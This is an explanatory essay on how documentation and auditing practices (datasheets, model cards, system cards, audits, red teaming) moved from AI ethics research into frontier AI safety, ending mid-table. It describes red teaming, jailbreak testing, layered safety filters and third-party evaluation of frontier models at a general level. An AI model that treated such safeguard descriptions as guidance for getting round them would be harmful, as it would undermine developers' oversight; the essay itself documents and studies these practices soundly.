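# How documentation and auditing practices moved from AI ethics into frontier AI safety

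## What were these practices, and what does it mean that they were transferred?

Documentation and auditing practices in artificial intelligence (AI) are ways of recording how people built an AI system, testing how it behaves and checking the results against a standard. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers who study unfair and harmful uses of AI built or adapted many of these practices. The companies that develop the most capable models now publish similar documents and commission similar tests, mostly to deal with severe risks such as models helping people with weapons or cyberattacks. People disagree about whether these companies credited the earlier researchers and whether they kept the practices' original purposes.

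Two documents, from 2018 and 2026, show how much the documentation of AI models has changed. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that anyone who releases a trained machine learning model should attach a "model card", one or two pages in which the developer states what the model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019 with two finished examples, one of them for a model that detects smiling faces in photographs. In April 2026, Anthropic released the language model Claude Opus 4.7 with what it calls a system card, which is 232 pages long according to *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary on the technology site allthings.how.

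Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, shows what such a document can cover. Its summary starts with chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known types but not with novel ones. It then covers the model's effect on the pace of AI research, the risk of catastrophe from a model with the wrong aims, and cyberattacks. Bias and political even-handedness appear further down.

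### Two communities

AI ethics researchers study the harms that AI systems do to people and groups. Many of them publish at two conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). In one typical study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women as much as 33% of the time. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites this result as motivation for its proposal. Mitchell and colleagues observed that the errors of systems like these had come to light only after people were harmed and complained.

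The other community works on severe risks from frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Its members work in the safety teams of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, in outside testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Frontier safety practice is the work they do to assess and limit these risks. Much of it consists of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can materially help in causing severe harm. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, list the capabilities that OpenAI's policy singled out: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting autonomously. Most of the harm has not happened yet, so this community relies more on tests and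 forecasts than on complaints from people a system has already harmed.

### Five practices and where they came from

A datasheet records a dataset's makers' answers to standard questions about how they made it, what it contains and how others should use it. Gebru and colleagues took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. A model card is a short document that a developer releases with a trained model, describing its intended uses, limits and performance across groups and conditions. Both formats came largely from ethics and accountability researchers, and Gebru co-wrote the papers that introduced them.

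An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review, usually before deployment, of how an automated system may affect people, with duties that follow from the result. This practice also came largely from ethics and accountability researchers. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues cited a 2018 report by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, for the idea, and wrote that the assessments were meant to help affected communities evaluate automated decision systems. By then, the Canadian government's rules for its own automated decisions already included such assessments.

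Audits have more varied origins. An audit is a systematic check of a system, or of the organisation behind it, against a standard or a claim. The model of an independent examiner who sees private records and publishes an opinion on them comes from financial auditing. Social science contributed the audit study, in which researchers send pairs of testers, alike except for race or sex, to apply for the same job or flat, and compare the responses. Researchers can use the same method when an algorithm produces the responses.

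Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. It came from military and security practice, so AI developers could have adopted it directly from computer security rather than through AI ethics. Manheim and colleagues define AI auditing broadly enough to include red teaming, while other writers treat them as separate practices.

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relation to the developer. In a first-party audit, the developer checks its own work. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the model card paper, and her colleagues published a procedure for this in January 2020. In a second-party audit, a contractor or partner of the developer checks the work, as when a company that makes hiring software pays a consultancy to test it. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of the developer.

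More independent auditors tend to have less access. Employees can see everything but have an interest in the result, and Manheim and colleagues warn that internal auditing easily turns into "safety-washing", an appearance of caution with little substance. Outsiders have no such interest but often see only the public product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise now common for frontier models, in which the developer gives an outside body some private access under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. This is usually called third-party evaluation. Whether it meets the standard of a third-party audit is disputed, since a tester who depends on the developer for access and permission to publish looks in some respects more like a second party.

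### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

The dates below for several of the later documentation formats come from *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared*, an overview by AI Usage Cards, which promotes its own format.

- March 2018: Gebru and colleagues post the first version of their datasheets paper.
- October 2018: Mitchell and colleagues post the model cards paper. The AI Now Institute's report on algorithmic impact assessments dates from the same year.
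- 2019: Canada puts algorithmic impact assessments at the centre of its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. IBM researchers publish FactSheets, a format that describes a whole AI service.
- January 2020: Raji and her colleagues publish their procedure for internal audits.
- April 2020: Brundage and colleagues recommend third-party audits, red teaming and bounties to AI developers.
- 2022: Emre Gursoy and Ioannis Kakadiaris propose an academic version of the system card.
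- 2023: OpenAI publishes a system card for its model GPT-4, along with results of red teaming. Anthropic and OpenAI publish safety frameworks, policies that tie levels of capability or risk to required safeguards. The UK sets up its AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. A US executive order, since revoked, calls for guidance on evaluating and auditing AI capabilities.
- 2024: The European Union adopts its AI Act, with special duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Researchers adapt the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, from aviation and nuclear power.
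- 2025: Manheim and colleagues call for a standing board to set standards for AI audits.
- January 2026: Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, and place the best current practice at the lowest of the four.
- September 22, 2026: Anthropic publishes the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.
- October 7, 2026: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) appears, a safety document with sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), health, hallucinations and deception of users.

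The ethics researchers' formats came first, then. But an earlier date is weak evidence of influence.

### What can move from one field to another

"Transfer" could mean at least four things here. Each can happen without the others.

A practice's name can transfer, but Anthropic uses these names loosely. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, the list of corrections includes a change from "model card" to "system card" on one page, while another entry still calls the previous model's document a model card. The company was therefore still using the older term that year, but that alone is little evidence of what it took from the 2018 proposal.

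The form of a practice, meaning its questions, sections or procedure, can move from one field to another. In disaggregated evaluation, for example, a developer reports performance separately for each group or condition instead of as one average. A safety team could adopt this procedure for attack types or languages without mentioning race or gender.

People can move between the two communities by changing jobs or writing for both. Author lists and affiliations make this the easiest of the four to check.

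The purpose of these practices is harder to identify. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to serve many readers, including developers, policymakers and people affected by a model, who might use the information in a card "to pursue remedies". That is a step towards public accountability, in which affected people or their representatives can demand answers from a developer and impose consequences. Brundage and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, mainly want to give users, investors, insurers and policymakers "justified confidence" that developers are building the technology safely and securely. This is closer to risk assurance, which means giving decision-makers justified confidence that specified risks are acceptably low. One document could serve both purposes, but it could also keep every heading of the old form and serve only one.

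Resemblance between two practices doesn't prove that one came from the other, mainly because both communities copied from the same older industries. Later sections therefore test name, form, people and purpose separately. Gebru and colleagues drew on electronics and clinical trials, and Mitchell and colleagues on vehicle crash tests and drug trials. Manheim and colleagues look to accounting, aviation, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. A frontier developer's document may therefore resemble a model card because both draw on drug labels. A citation, a shared author or an adopter's own account of where the idea came from would be better evidence, though a citation shows only that someone knew of the earlier work.

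### An early meeting point

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published in April 2020, provides evidence of this better kind. It has 59 authors from 30 institutions. Of its five lead authors, Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger worked at OpenAI, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield worked at Cambridge centres including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jasmine Wang had done part of the work while at OpenAI. Other authors came from Google, universities and the Partnership on AI, a membership body for companies and civil society groups.

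"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" started from a complaint familiar from AI ethics. More than 80 organisations had published principles for AI, but the principles were not binding, and outsiders could not check whether a company kept to them. The paper urged developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence. It covered claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy alike. Three of its ten recommendations matter most here.

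They asked for a task force to work out how to conduct and fund third-party auditing. They reasoned that developers have fair grounds to keep some information private, but that this privacy also lets developers escape scrutiny. An auditor with secure access to the private material could check a claim without publishing the secrets. They left open who should do the auditing, and sketched arrangements ranging from a body with government-backed power to impose penalties to internal audits with partly published results.

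They recommended that AI developers run red teaming exercises on their own systems and share their methods with one another. They thought developers often failed to foresee how their systems might fail or be misused, and that people outside a project could more easily think like an attacker. They took the concept from computer security, and limited the discussion to safety and security because those were the contributing authors' areas of expertise.

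The recommendation on bounties connects the two communities most directly. Software companies pay outsiders who report security bugs. Brundage and colleagues proposed that AI developers do the same for reports of bias and safety failures, an idea that co-author JB Rubinovitz had put forward for bias in 2018. They suggested that developers could add such offers to model cards and datasheets, to give outsiders a reason to look for faults missing from the documentation. They also remarked that documentation work had so far focused more on bias than on safety. This in effect invited others to extend the format to safety, three years before OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.

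The paper's reference list shows that its authors knew where these formats came from. It includes the datasheets and model cards papers, the internal audit procedure by Raji and her colleagues, two AI Now reports and a study of racial bias in a healthcare algorithm. None of the fifteen people who wrote the datasheets and model cards papers is among the 59 authors, though one of the 59, Jingying Yang, had written an overview of AI documentation with Raji the year before. The authors also acknowledged that fewer than a third of the participants in the April 2019 workshop where the project began were women, and that women of colour were under-represented even though many had relevant expertise.

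This evidence shows that by April 2020 people at OpenAI knew the ethics researchers' formats, cited them and wanted developers to build on them. It does not show that OpenAI's later system cards came out of the 2020 recommendations, because the team writing the cards may not have read those recommendations, despite the 59 names on them.

Brundage is again the lead author of the 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing, joined by six of his co-authors from 2020. The earlier call for research into third-party auditing has grown into a detailed scheme, with levels of assurance and rules on auditors' financial ties. In 2020, an auditor was to check claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. Brundage and colleagues' 2026 definition of frontier AI auditing covers checking "safety and security claims" and checking a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Theft of user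 data is still among their four categories of risk, but fairness to groups of people does not appear in the definition or in any of the categories.

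## What were datasheets and model cards designed to do?

Developers often build AI systems from datasets and trained models that other people made. In 2018 they could rarely find out how those people had collected the data, or which people the model tended to fail for. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets to deal with the first problem, and seven months later Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards to deal with the second.

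### Datasheets

The comparison with electronics explains much of the design. Real capacitors differ in various ways from the ideal ones engineers can assume on paper, and whether a particular flaw matters depends on the circuit, so engineers use each part's datasheet to judge whether it is suitable. Gebru and colleagues thought datasets needed datasheets too, because a skew in the data can affect a whole system, much as a faulty capacitor can affect a whole circuit.

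The analogy is weaker when it comes to testing. Component makers follow international standards for manufacturing and testing, which nearly 20,000 experts help write. Dataset makers had no such agreed tests, so a datasheet for a dataset would mostly be its makers' own account.

In the January 2020 version of the proposal, the questions follow seven stages of a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing (which includes cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset makers to read every question before collecting any data, since thinking about the answers might change what they did. They also worded the questions to discourage simple yes-or-no answers.

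Under composition, the makers say whether the dataset identifies groups by age or gender, how large each group is, and whether anyone could pick out individuals. Under collection, they say who gathered the data and how much any crowdworkers earned. If the data is about people, they also say whether those people knew about the collection, consented to it, and can withdraw their consent. Under uses, they name anything in the data that could lead to unfair treatment, and any tasks for which nobody should use the dataset.

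Gebru and colleagues tried out their questions by filling in a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people that researchers released in 2007 for work on face recognition. Software had collected the pictures from news sites. The people in them had not consented, and the datasheet lists ethics board review as "unknown". According to a later count, 77.5% of the people were male and 83.5% were White. The datasheet warns against using the set for high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement. It also describes the risk of harm as minimal because the pictures were already public, which is hard to reconcile with that warning. Some of the gaps are probably there because Gebru and colleagues were working from published sources about somebody else's dataset.

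Gebru and colleagues also tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. An early draft had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, which teams tended to avoid. The researchers deleted the section and moved each question to the stage where it applied. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

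Datasheets were meant mainly for the people who make datasets and the people who use them. Gebru and colleagues thought datasheets might also help policymakers, consumer advocates, people whose data is in a dataset and communities affected by models trained on it. They opposed automating the writing of datasheets because they wanted dataset makers to reflect on their choices. They did not present a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

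### Model cards

Mitchell and colleagues divided the model card into nine sections. The table gives the purpose of each, with an example from the card they wrote for a smile detector.

| Section | What the developer records | Smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, its version, type and licence, and a contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
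| Intended use | The uses and users in mind, and uses to avoid | Fun applications such as cartoon smiles; not for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that could change performance | Gender and age tested; skin type, camera and lighting relevant but untested |
| Metrics | The measures chosen, any cut-off score, and the uncertainty | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
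| Evaluation data | The test data and the reasons for choosing it | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same for training data, where possible | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for factors combined | Error rates by gender, by age and by both |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them | The faces belong to public figures |
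| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else a user should know | No labels for race or skin type; only two gender categories |

The section on intended use borrows from the warning labels on food and toys. A developer might write that a model works only on black-and-white images, and point users with colour images to another one. The section on factors lists those that could affect the model's performance separately from those the developer tested, and the developer has to explain any difference. For example, CelebA has no skin-type labels, so Mitchell and colleagues could not check the smile detector for the errors on darker-skinned women that had helped to prompt their proposal, and they disclosed this gap on its card.

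Different readers care about different errors. Someone running a surveillance system mainly wants a low rate of false negatives, or missed targets, while the people under surveillance would rather have a low rate of false positives, or wrong matches. Mitchell and colleagues recommended that developers list all the error rates and explain which ones they had prioritized.

The smile detector's four overall error rates lay between 4% and 14% at the chosen cut-off, but its errors varied by group. An unusually large share of the older men it labelled as smiling were not smiling, and it missed a larger share of real smiles in men as a whole than in women. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might not suit a diverse audience, and would work best where finding a smile matters more than ruling one out, such as picking out "fun moments" from an album.

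Their second card covers a model that the company Jigsaw built in 2017 to score how "toxic" an online comment is, meaning how likely it is to drive people out of a discussion. Real comments that mention minority groups are disproportionately abusive, so a model can wrongly learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. To test for this, Mitchell and colleagues created artificial sentences by filling templates with different identity terms. For each term, they measured how well the scores separated toxic sentences from harmless ones, against a shared background of other sentences. The first version of the model did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", as some of its users had already reported. By version 5, after Jigsaw's work on bias, performance was much more even across terms. The difference between the versions shows why a card needs updating with every release. Mitchell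 and colleagues acknowledge in the card that the synthetic test covers only a small set of very specific comments.

Mitchell and colleagues named seven kinds of reader for model cards. Six are machine learning practitioners, model developers, software developers, organisations considering a purchase, policymakers, and individuals with some technical knowledge. The seventh is people affected by a model. They would need to know that somebody had used the model on them before they could seek a remedy, but the proposal doesn't require anyone to tell them. The closest thing to a channel for complaints is the contact address under model details.

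### Reporting results by group

The main technical idea in the model card is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a model's results separately for each group. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 cases, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The model gets 2% of group A wrong, which is 18 errors, and 30% of group B, which is 30 errors. The overall error rate is 4.8%, and a buyer who sees only that figure would think the model works well for everybody. The overall rate stays low because group B is small, so failures are easiest to miss in the groups with the fewest test cases.

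Splitting the results by one characteristic at a time can also miss a failure. In this invented example, the table gives the number of errors in 100 test cases for each combination of gender and age.

| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 20 of 200 |
| Women | 18 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 20 of 200 |
| Both genders | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 40 of 400 |

The model is nine times as likely to be wrong about an older man as about a younger one, even though its error rate is 10% for men, women, younger people and older people. A developer who checked gender and age separately would find no difference.

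Mitchell and colleagues took this concern from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, whose work on intersectionality examines how characteristics such as race and gender act together. Crenshaw discussed a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The company hired White women as secretaries and Black men for factory work. The judges reasoned that because it hired both women and Black people, it could not be discriminating.

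Error rates are less certain for smaller groups. With 30 errors in 100 cases, the true error rate plausibly lies between 21% and 39%. With 3 errors in 10 cases, it could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so Mitchell and colleagues wanted confidence intervals beside the figures. The method also requires knowing which group each person belongs to, so a developer may have to collect sensitive information, such as race and gender, to find out whether a model treats people fairly. An outsider who guesses race or gender from a photograph may be wrong, so they recommend labels that people have chosen for themselves, or else labels clearly marked as other people's perceptions.

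### FactSheets and ABOUT ML

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) extended this work by proposing a document for a whole AI service, which may contain several models. The researchers, all at IBM, modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a standard document in which a manufacturer describes a product's history and the safety and performance tests it has passed. The AI provider would fill in a factsheet covering the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance, and customers would examine it. Arnold and colleagues counted fairness and explainability as parts of safety, so at IBM in 2018 "safety" already covered much of what AI ethics researchers studied.

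By 2019 there were several competing documentation formats, and the Partnership on AI began a project called ABOUT ML to get many organisations to agree on one standard practice. *ABOUT ML* (Raji and Yang, 2019) described the plan. It cited work at IBM, Microsoft and Google, and Canada's algorithmic impact assessment, as signs that companies and governments were turning to documentation as a practical form of transparency.

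### How developers filled in the cards

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, adopted the model card as its standard format, so researchers could study cards in bulk. For *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) collected every model on the site as of October 1, 2022. Of the 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The team used keywords in the headings and text to detect which of the usual sections each card contained. The next table compares all the cards with those of the 100 most downloaded models.

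| Section present | All cards | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained a model and left out how well it worked or where it failed. When they did report results, they usually gave one figure for the whole test set, so the central idea of the 2018 proposal was largely missing. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses mentioned misuse or uses to avoid. There were few sections on environmental impact, and software had written most of them automatically.

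The share of cards with a limitations section was also falling by roughly 0.3 percentage points a week, after controlling for model type. Liang and colleagues interpret this as growing reluctance to discuss limitations. They may be right, but an influx of hobbyists posting quick experiments would produce the same trend, and the number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks. A keyword search also doesn't measure how carefully a section was written.

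The same team tested whether adding a detailed card increases a model's downloads. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. The new cards averaged nearly 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team posted them in two batches a week apart and tracked downloads for three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models with unchanged pages as a comparison group. In the second batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with a confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the first batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group.

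Liang and colleagues suggested that Thanksgiving had hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within about three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference. The experiment is weak evidence that cards attract users. Download counts also don't measure whether people chose more suitable models, which was the proposal's aim.

Later studies found similar gaps. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 Hugging Face cards from July 2024 and found that 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% repeated text word for word from a set of 2,672 cards. Copying can be reasonable, since a model adapted from another may inherit its flaws, but copied text doesn't describe what the adaptation changed.

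In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew 43 ethical requirements from sources that included 26 guidelines on AI ethics and three documentation templates, then looked for them in ten model cards and three earlier studies of cards. The ten cards consistently described data, training and results, but covered fairness, explainability and users' autonomy much less. Developers also rarely explained which factors affected accuracy, although the original template has a section for this. The sample was small, and five of the cards came from a pool that earlier studies had praised, so ordinary cards may well be worse.

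Puhlfürß and colleagues thought the model card template might be partly to blame, because it treats ethical considerations as a vague topic near the end. This fits Gebru and colleagues' earlier observation that product teams avoided a separate section on ethics. They split up that section in their datasheet, but the model card kept its ethics section.

How complete model cards appear depends heavily on which ones a researcher picks. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, and about 60% named uses to avoid. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can understand the model's workings. This sample is too different from Liang and colleagues' 32,111 cards to show that developers had improved. For *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), Peng,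 Heyn and Horkoff looked for good examples, choosing ten model cards and ten datasheets from research that cited the original proposals. They found plenty of information that engineers could turn into formal product requirements, along with repetition and uneven detail. The format can therefore work when developers fill it in carefully.

There is less evidence about datasets, although *Navigating Dataset Documentation in ML* covers all 7,433 dataset cards that were on Hugging Face at the time. Rao and colleagues cite research that found the same imbalance in dataset documentation, where dataset descriptions were usually complete but advice on appropriate use got very little attention.

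### The limits of self-description

One objection to model cards is that voluntary self-description encourages developers to leave things out. The developer chooses the tests, the groups and the wording, and may lose customers by being frank. Liang and colleagues noted that nobody checks whether a model card is balanced, whereas scientific papers go through peer review. If a result is missing, an outside reader often can't tell whether the developer found no problem, found one and didn't report it, or never looked.

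Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)". They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading claims, whether deliberate or not. They therefore called the model card one tool among many, and suggested combining it with third-party audits, adversarial testing and feedback from a wider range of users. Gebru and colleagues warned that a datasheet could expose an organisation to legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the answers short.

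The studies of Hugging Face don't show that developers were hiding things. In the company's own research, users considered the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write, and Rao and colleagues point out that even experts struggle to foresee a model's risks. Many of the models also come from individuals with no customers to lose, and it is more natural to suspect concealment when a company sells the model.

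Better tools might help if effort is the main obstacle. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) introduced DocML, a program that nudges developers to complete their cards. Rao and colleagues built a system that drafts a risk report from existing cards and records of real incidents, and 74% of the 50 developers in an early trial preferred it to an ordinary card. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can write whole model and data cards from a research paper, arguing that people can't write them by hand fast enough to keep up with new models. Gebru and colleagues opposed this kind of automation, and one of Zhang and colleagues' results suggests a reason for caution, since software can't report ethical judgements that developers never made. When three language models drafted the same cards, their sections on ethical considerations agreed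 closely, mostly because the source documents contained so little on the subject.

Some problems would have remained even if developers had been more honest. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) argued that the original template suits an older kind of model that does one job, such as detecting smiles. A general-purpose model does many jobs, and its score on a test can change considerably with the wording of the prompt. Mitchell and colleagues' template does not require developers to record which test and prompt produced each score, and it has no dedicated place for safety tests or risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues designed a format with room for all of these and tried it on three models. For two of them, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 4B, they had no third-party risk assessment to enter.

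## How did the model card become the system card?

OpenAI published model cards from 2019 and system cards from 2022. It usually named the earlier work it drew on, so there is good evidence of how the system card developed from the model card. The term "system card" came from Meta, which used it for a rather different document.

### OpenAI's first model cards

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019, holding back the larger versions while it studied how people might misuse them. It wrote a model card in August and updated it in November, when it released the largest version. The *GPT-2 model card* (2019) opens by crediting Mitchell and colleagues' paper as its inspiration.

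OpenAI published the card because of bias. Its announcement of the largest version listed five findings and mentioned the model card only under the fifth, which was that researchers needed standards for studying bias. The other four concerned how convincing people found the model's text, how extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, how hard machine-written text is to detect, and whether anyone had misused the model so far. OpenAI had also run its own small test for gender, race and religious bias, and used the results in the card. In 2019, then, OpenAI used the model card much as the ethics researchers had intended, and mostly discussed misuse elsewhere.

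The GPT-2 page on Hugging Face quotes some of the model card's advice. OpenAI did not support uses that needed the text to be true, because models like GPT-2 do not distinguish fact from fiction. It also advised against putting the model into systems that interact with people unless the builders first studied the relevant biases. Anyone could download GPT-2, so OpenAI could warn users but could not filter what the model wrote or cut off people who misused it.

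*Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI's GPT Models* (Xu and Mustafaraj, 2024) dates the GPT-3 model card to September 2020. OpenAI's *GPT-3* repository lists the card alongside samples of the model's writing and a record of test questions that also appeared in the training data. Also in September 2020, OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020) for a model that summarises text cited Mitchell and colleagues along with *Lessons from Archives*, a paper on data collection that Gebru co-wrote. In its *InstructGPT Model Card* of January 2022, OpenAI still said that it was following Mitchell and colleagues.

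DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used both of the ethics researchers' formats in *Scaling Language Models*, its December 2021 paper on the language model Gopher. The appendices include a model card for Gopher and a datasheet for its training text. Large developers had therefore adopted the formats, under their original names, before any of them published a system card.

OpenAI let people download GPT-2, but it kept GPT-3 on its own computers and had customers send their prompts there. The company could therefore decide who used the model, what they could use it for and which replies to block. From 2020, OpenAI had a system around the model to document, although it kept calling its documents model cards until 2022.

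### Meta's system cards

Meta's first system card, published on February 23, 2022, described how Instagram orders the posts in a person's feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explained the format by noting that the company's products combine many models and that the same model can have different effects in different products. A model that recognises what is in a photograph might help one product find harmful posts and another recommend interesting ones. A mistake could get someone's post removed in the first product but only show someone a dull picture in the second, and the model card would be the same for both.

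*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, set out the format of Meta's system card, which contained model cards instead of replacing them. The reader starts from a diagram of the system's parts, which include ordinary software and human reviewers as well as models, and can open a model card for each model. The system card also shows how the system handles a real input, and can let the reader change the input to see how the result changes.

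Meta hoped that both ordinary users and experts would understand its system cards. The pilot came from Instagram's Equity team, which had earlier introduced model cards at Instagram to make staff think about unintended consequences before a launch. In June 2023, Meta published 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2023). Its *System cards* page now also lists systems that generate text and images.

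Meta expected its system cards to go out of date quickly because its systems change constantly, and it considered adding the date of the last update. It also expected that a detailed card could help people attack or game the system. Procope and colleagues suggested showing different readers different amounts of detail. An ordinary user might learn which personal information the system uses and how to opt out, while a specialist could examine the models.

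### DALL·E 2 and GPT-4

In April 2022, OpenAI gave a small group of people access to DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, and published a document called "DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations". OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to that document, and the linked file is named "system-card". OpenAI may have chosen that name in April, two months after Meta's announcement, or renamed the file later.

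According to the extract in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, the document covers potential risks and the measures against them during the preview. Many of those measures lay outside the model. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page, filters rejected prompts and uploaded images that might break the company's rules, software and staff watched for misuse, and OpenAI added users gradually. The system described in the document changed within weeks. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that by May 18 people had made over 3 million images and the company had already improved its text filters.

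OpenAI also began doing this work earlier. Outside researchers were still testing GPT-3 for bias while companies were using it commercially. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said of this overlap that "maybe that should change for future models", according to a press report collected by the AI Incident Database. For DALL·E 2, the company asked 23 outside researchers to look for problems and kept the preview small. A document written before a wide release can influence the decision to release, whereas the GPT-2 card mostly advised people who already had the model.

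OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* followed in March 2023. It runs to 60 pages, according to the LessWrong thread *GPT-4*, and OpenAI also included it in the 98-page technical report on the model. In a footnote to the introduction, OpenAI says that the document takes inspiration from model cards and system cards, citing Mitchell and colleagues' paper, Meta's announcement and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 document. OpenAI repeated the sentence in the DALL·E 3 card later that year.

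By OpenAI's account, the system card derives from the ethics researchers' model card, partly by way of Meta, though OpenAI doesn't say in the footnote which ideas came from which source. OpenAI took up Meta's term and its broader unit of analysis, explaining in the same footnote that the system includes measures outside the model, such as usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. It did not take up Meta's diagram of components, its demonstrations or its emphasis on ordinary users. Meta had wanted to explain how several models produce a result, while OpenAI mainly wanted to explain what could go wrong with one model and what it had done about it.

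The two uses of the term still coexist. According to *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration describes system cards as disclosures about entire AI systems, which are often made of several models or other components. This definition is close to Meta's. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 fits this definition less well, because the company excluded versions that customers had trained further and the model's ability to read images.

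### Why document the whole system?

The argument for a system card is that the risk people face when they use a model depends on more than the model's own behaviour. Suppose a company sends its model 1,000 requests for dangerous instructions, and the model complies with 200 of them. The company then adds a filter that blocks 150 of those 200 replies. The model's failure rate is 20%, but only 50 harmful replies reach the user, so the product's failure rate is 5%.

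The 5% figure matters to people who use the company's product, while the 20% figure matters to businesses that build on the model without the filter and to anyone worried about thieves copying the model. Comparing the two shows how much depends on the filter. If the company reports only the lower figure, readers can't tell whether it has a safe model or an unsafe one with a good filter.

OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4 by comparing two versions of the model. "GPT-4-early" could follow instructions but had minimal safeguards, and OpenAI used it to show the risks of such a model. "GPT-4-launch" had further training to make it more helpful and less harmful. OpenAI printed the two versions' replies to harmful requests side by side, and warned that it had picked the examples by hand. The comparison mainly shows what the extra training did, and gives much less evidence of how well the filters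 and monitoring around the model worked.

Later image systems have more safeguards outside the model. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI described how ChatGPT, which writes the prompts, refuses some requests and how other software checks the prompts. The "safety stack" section of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card describes four protections. ChatGPT may refuse a request before sending it on, one set of classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) checks the text, another checks uploaded images, and a final check covers the finished image before the user sees it. A card for the image model alone would leave out most of these protections.

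Safeguards can also cause harm, which is another reason to document them. Even a filter that wrongly blocks only 1% of harmless requests may disproportionately affect one group. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI gave the example of a filter that allows a harmless love story about a heterosexual couple but marks a similar story with queer characters as unsafe. It added that a model might refuse to write discriminatory text about one group but agree to write it about another. Testing for these disparities requires disaggregated evaluation of the whole system, so the ethics researchers' method still applied after the move from models to systems, if anything in more places.

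### What happened to the original sections?

The table compares the nine sections of Mitchell and colleagues' template with the GPT-4 System Card.

| Section of the model card | GPT-4 System Card | Change |
|---|---|---|
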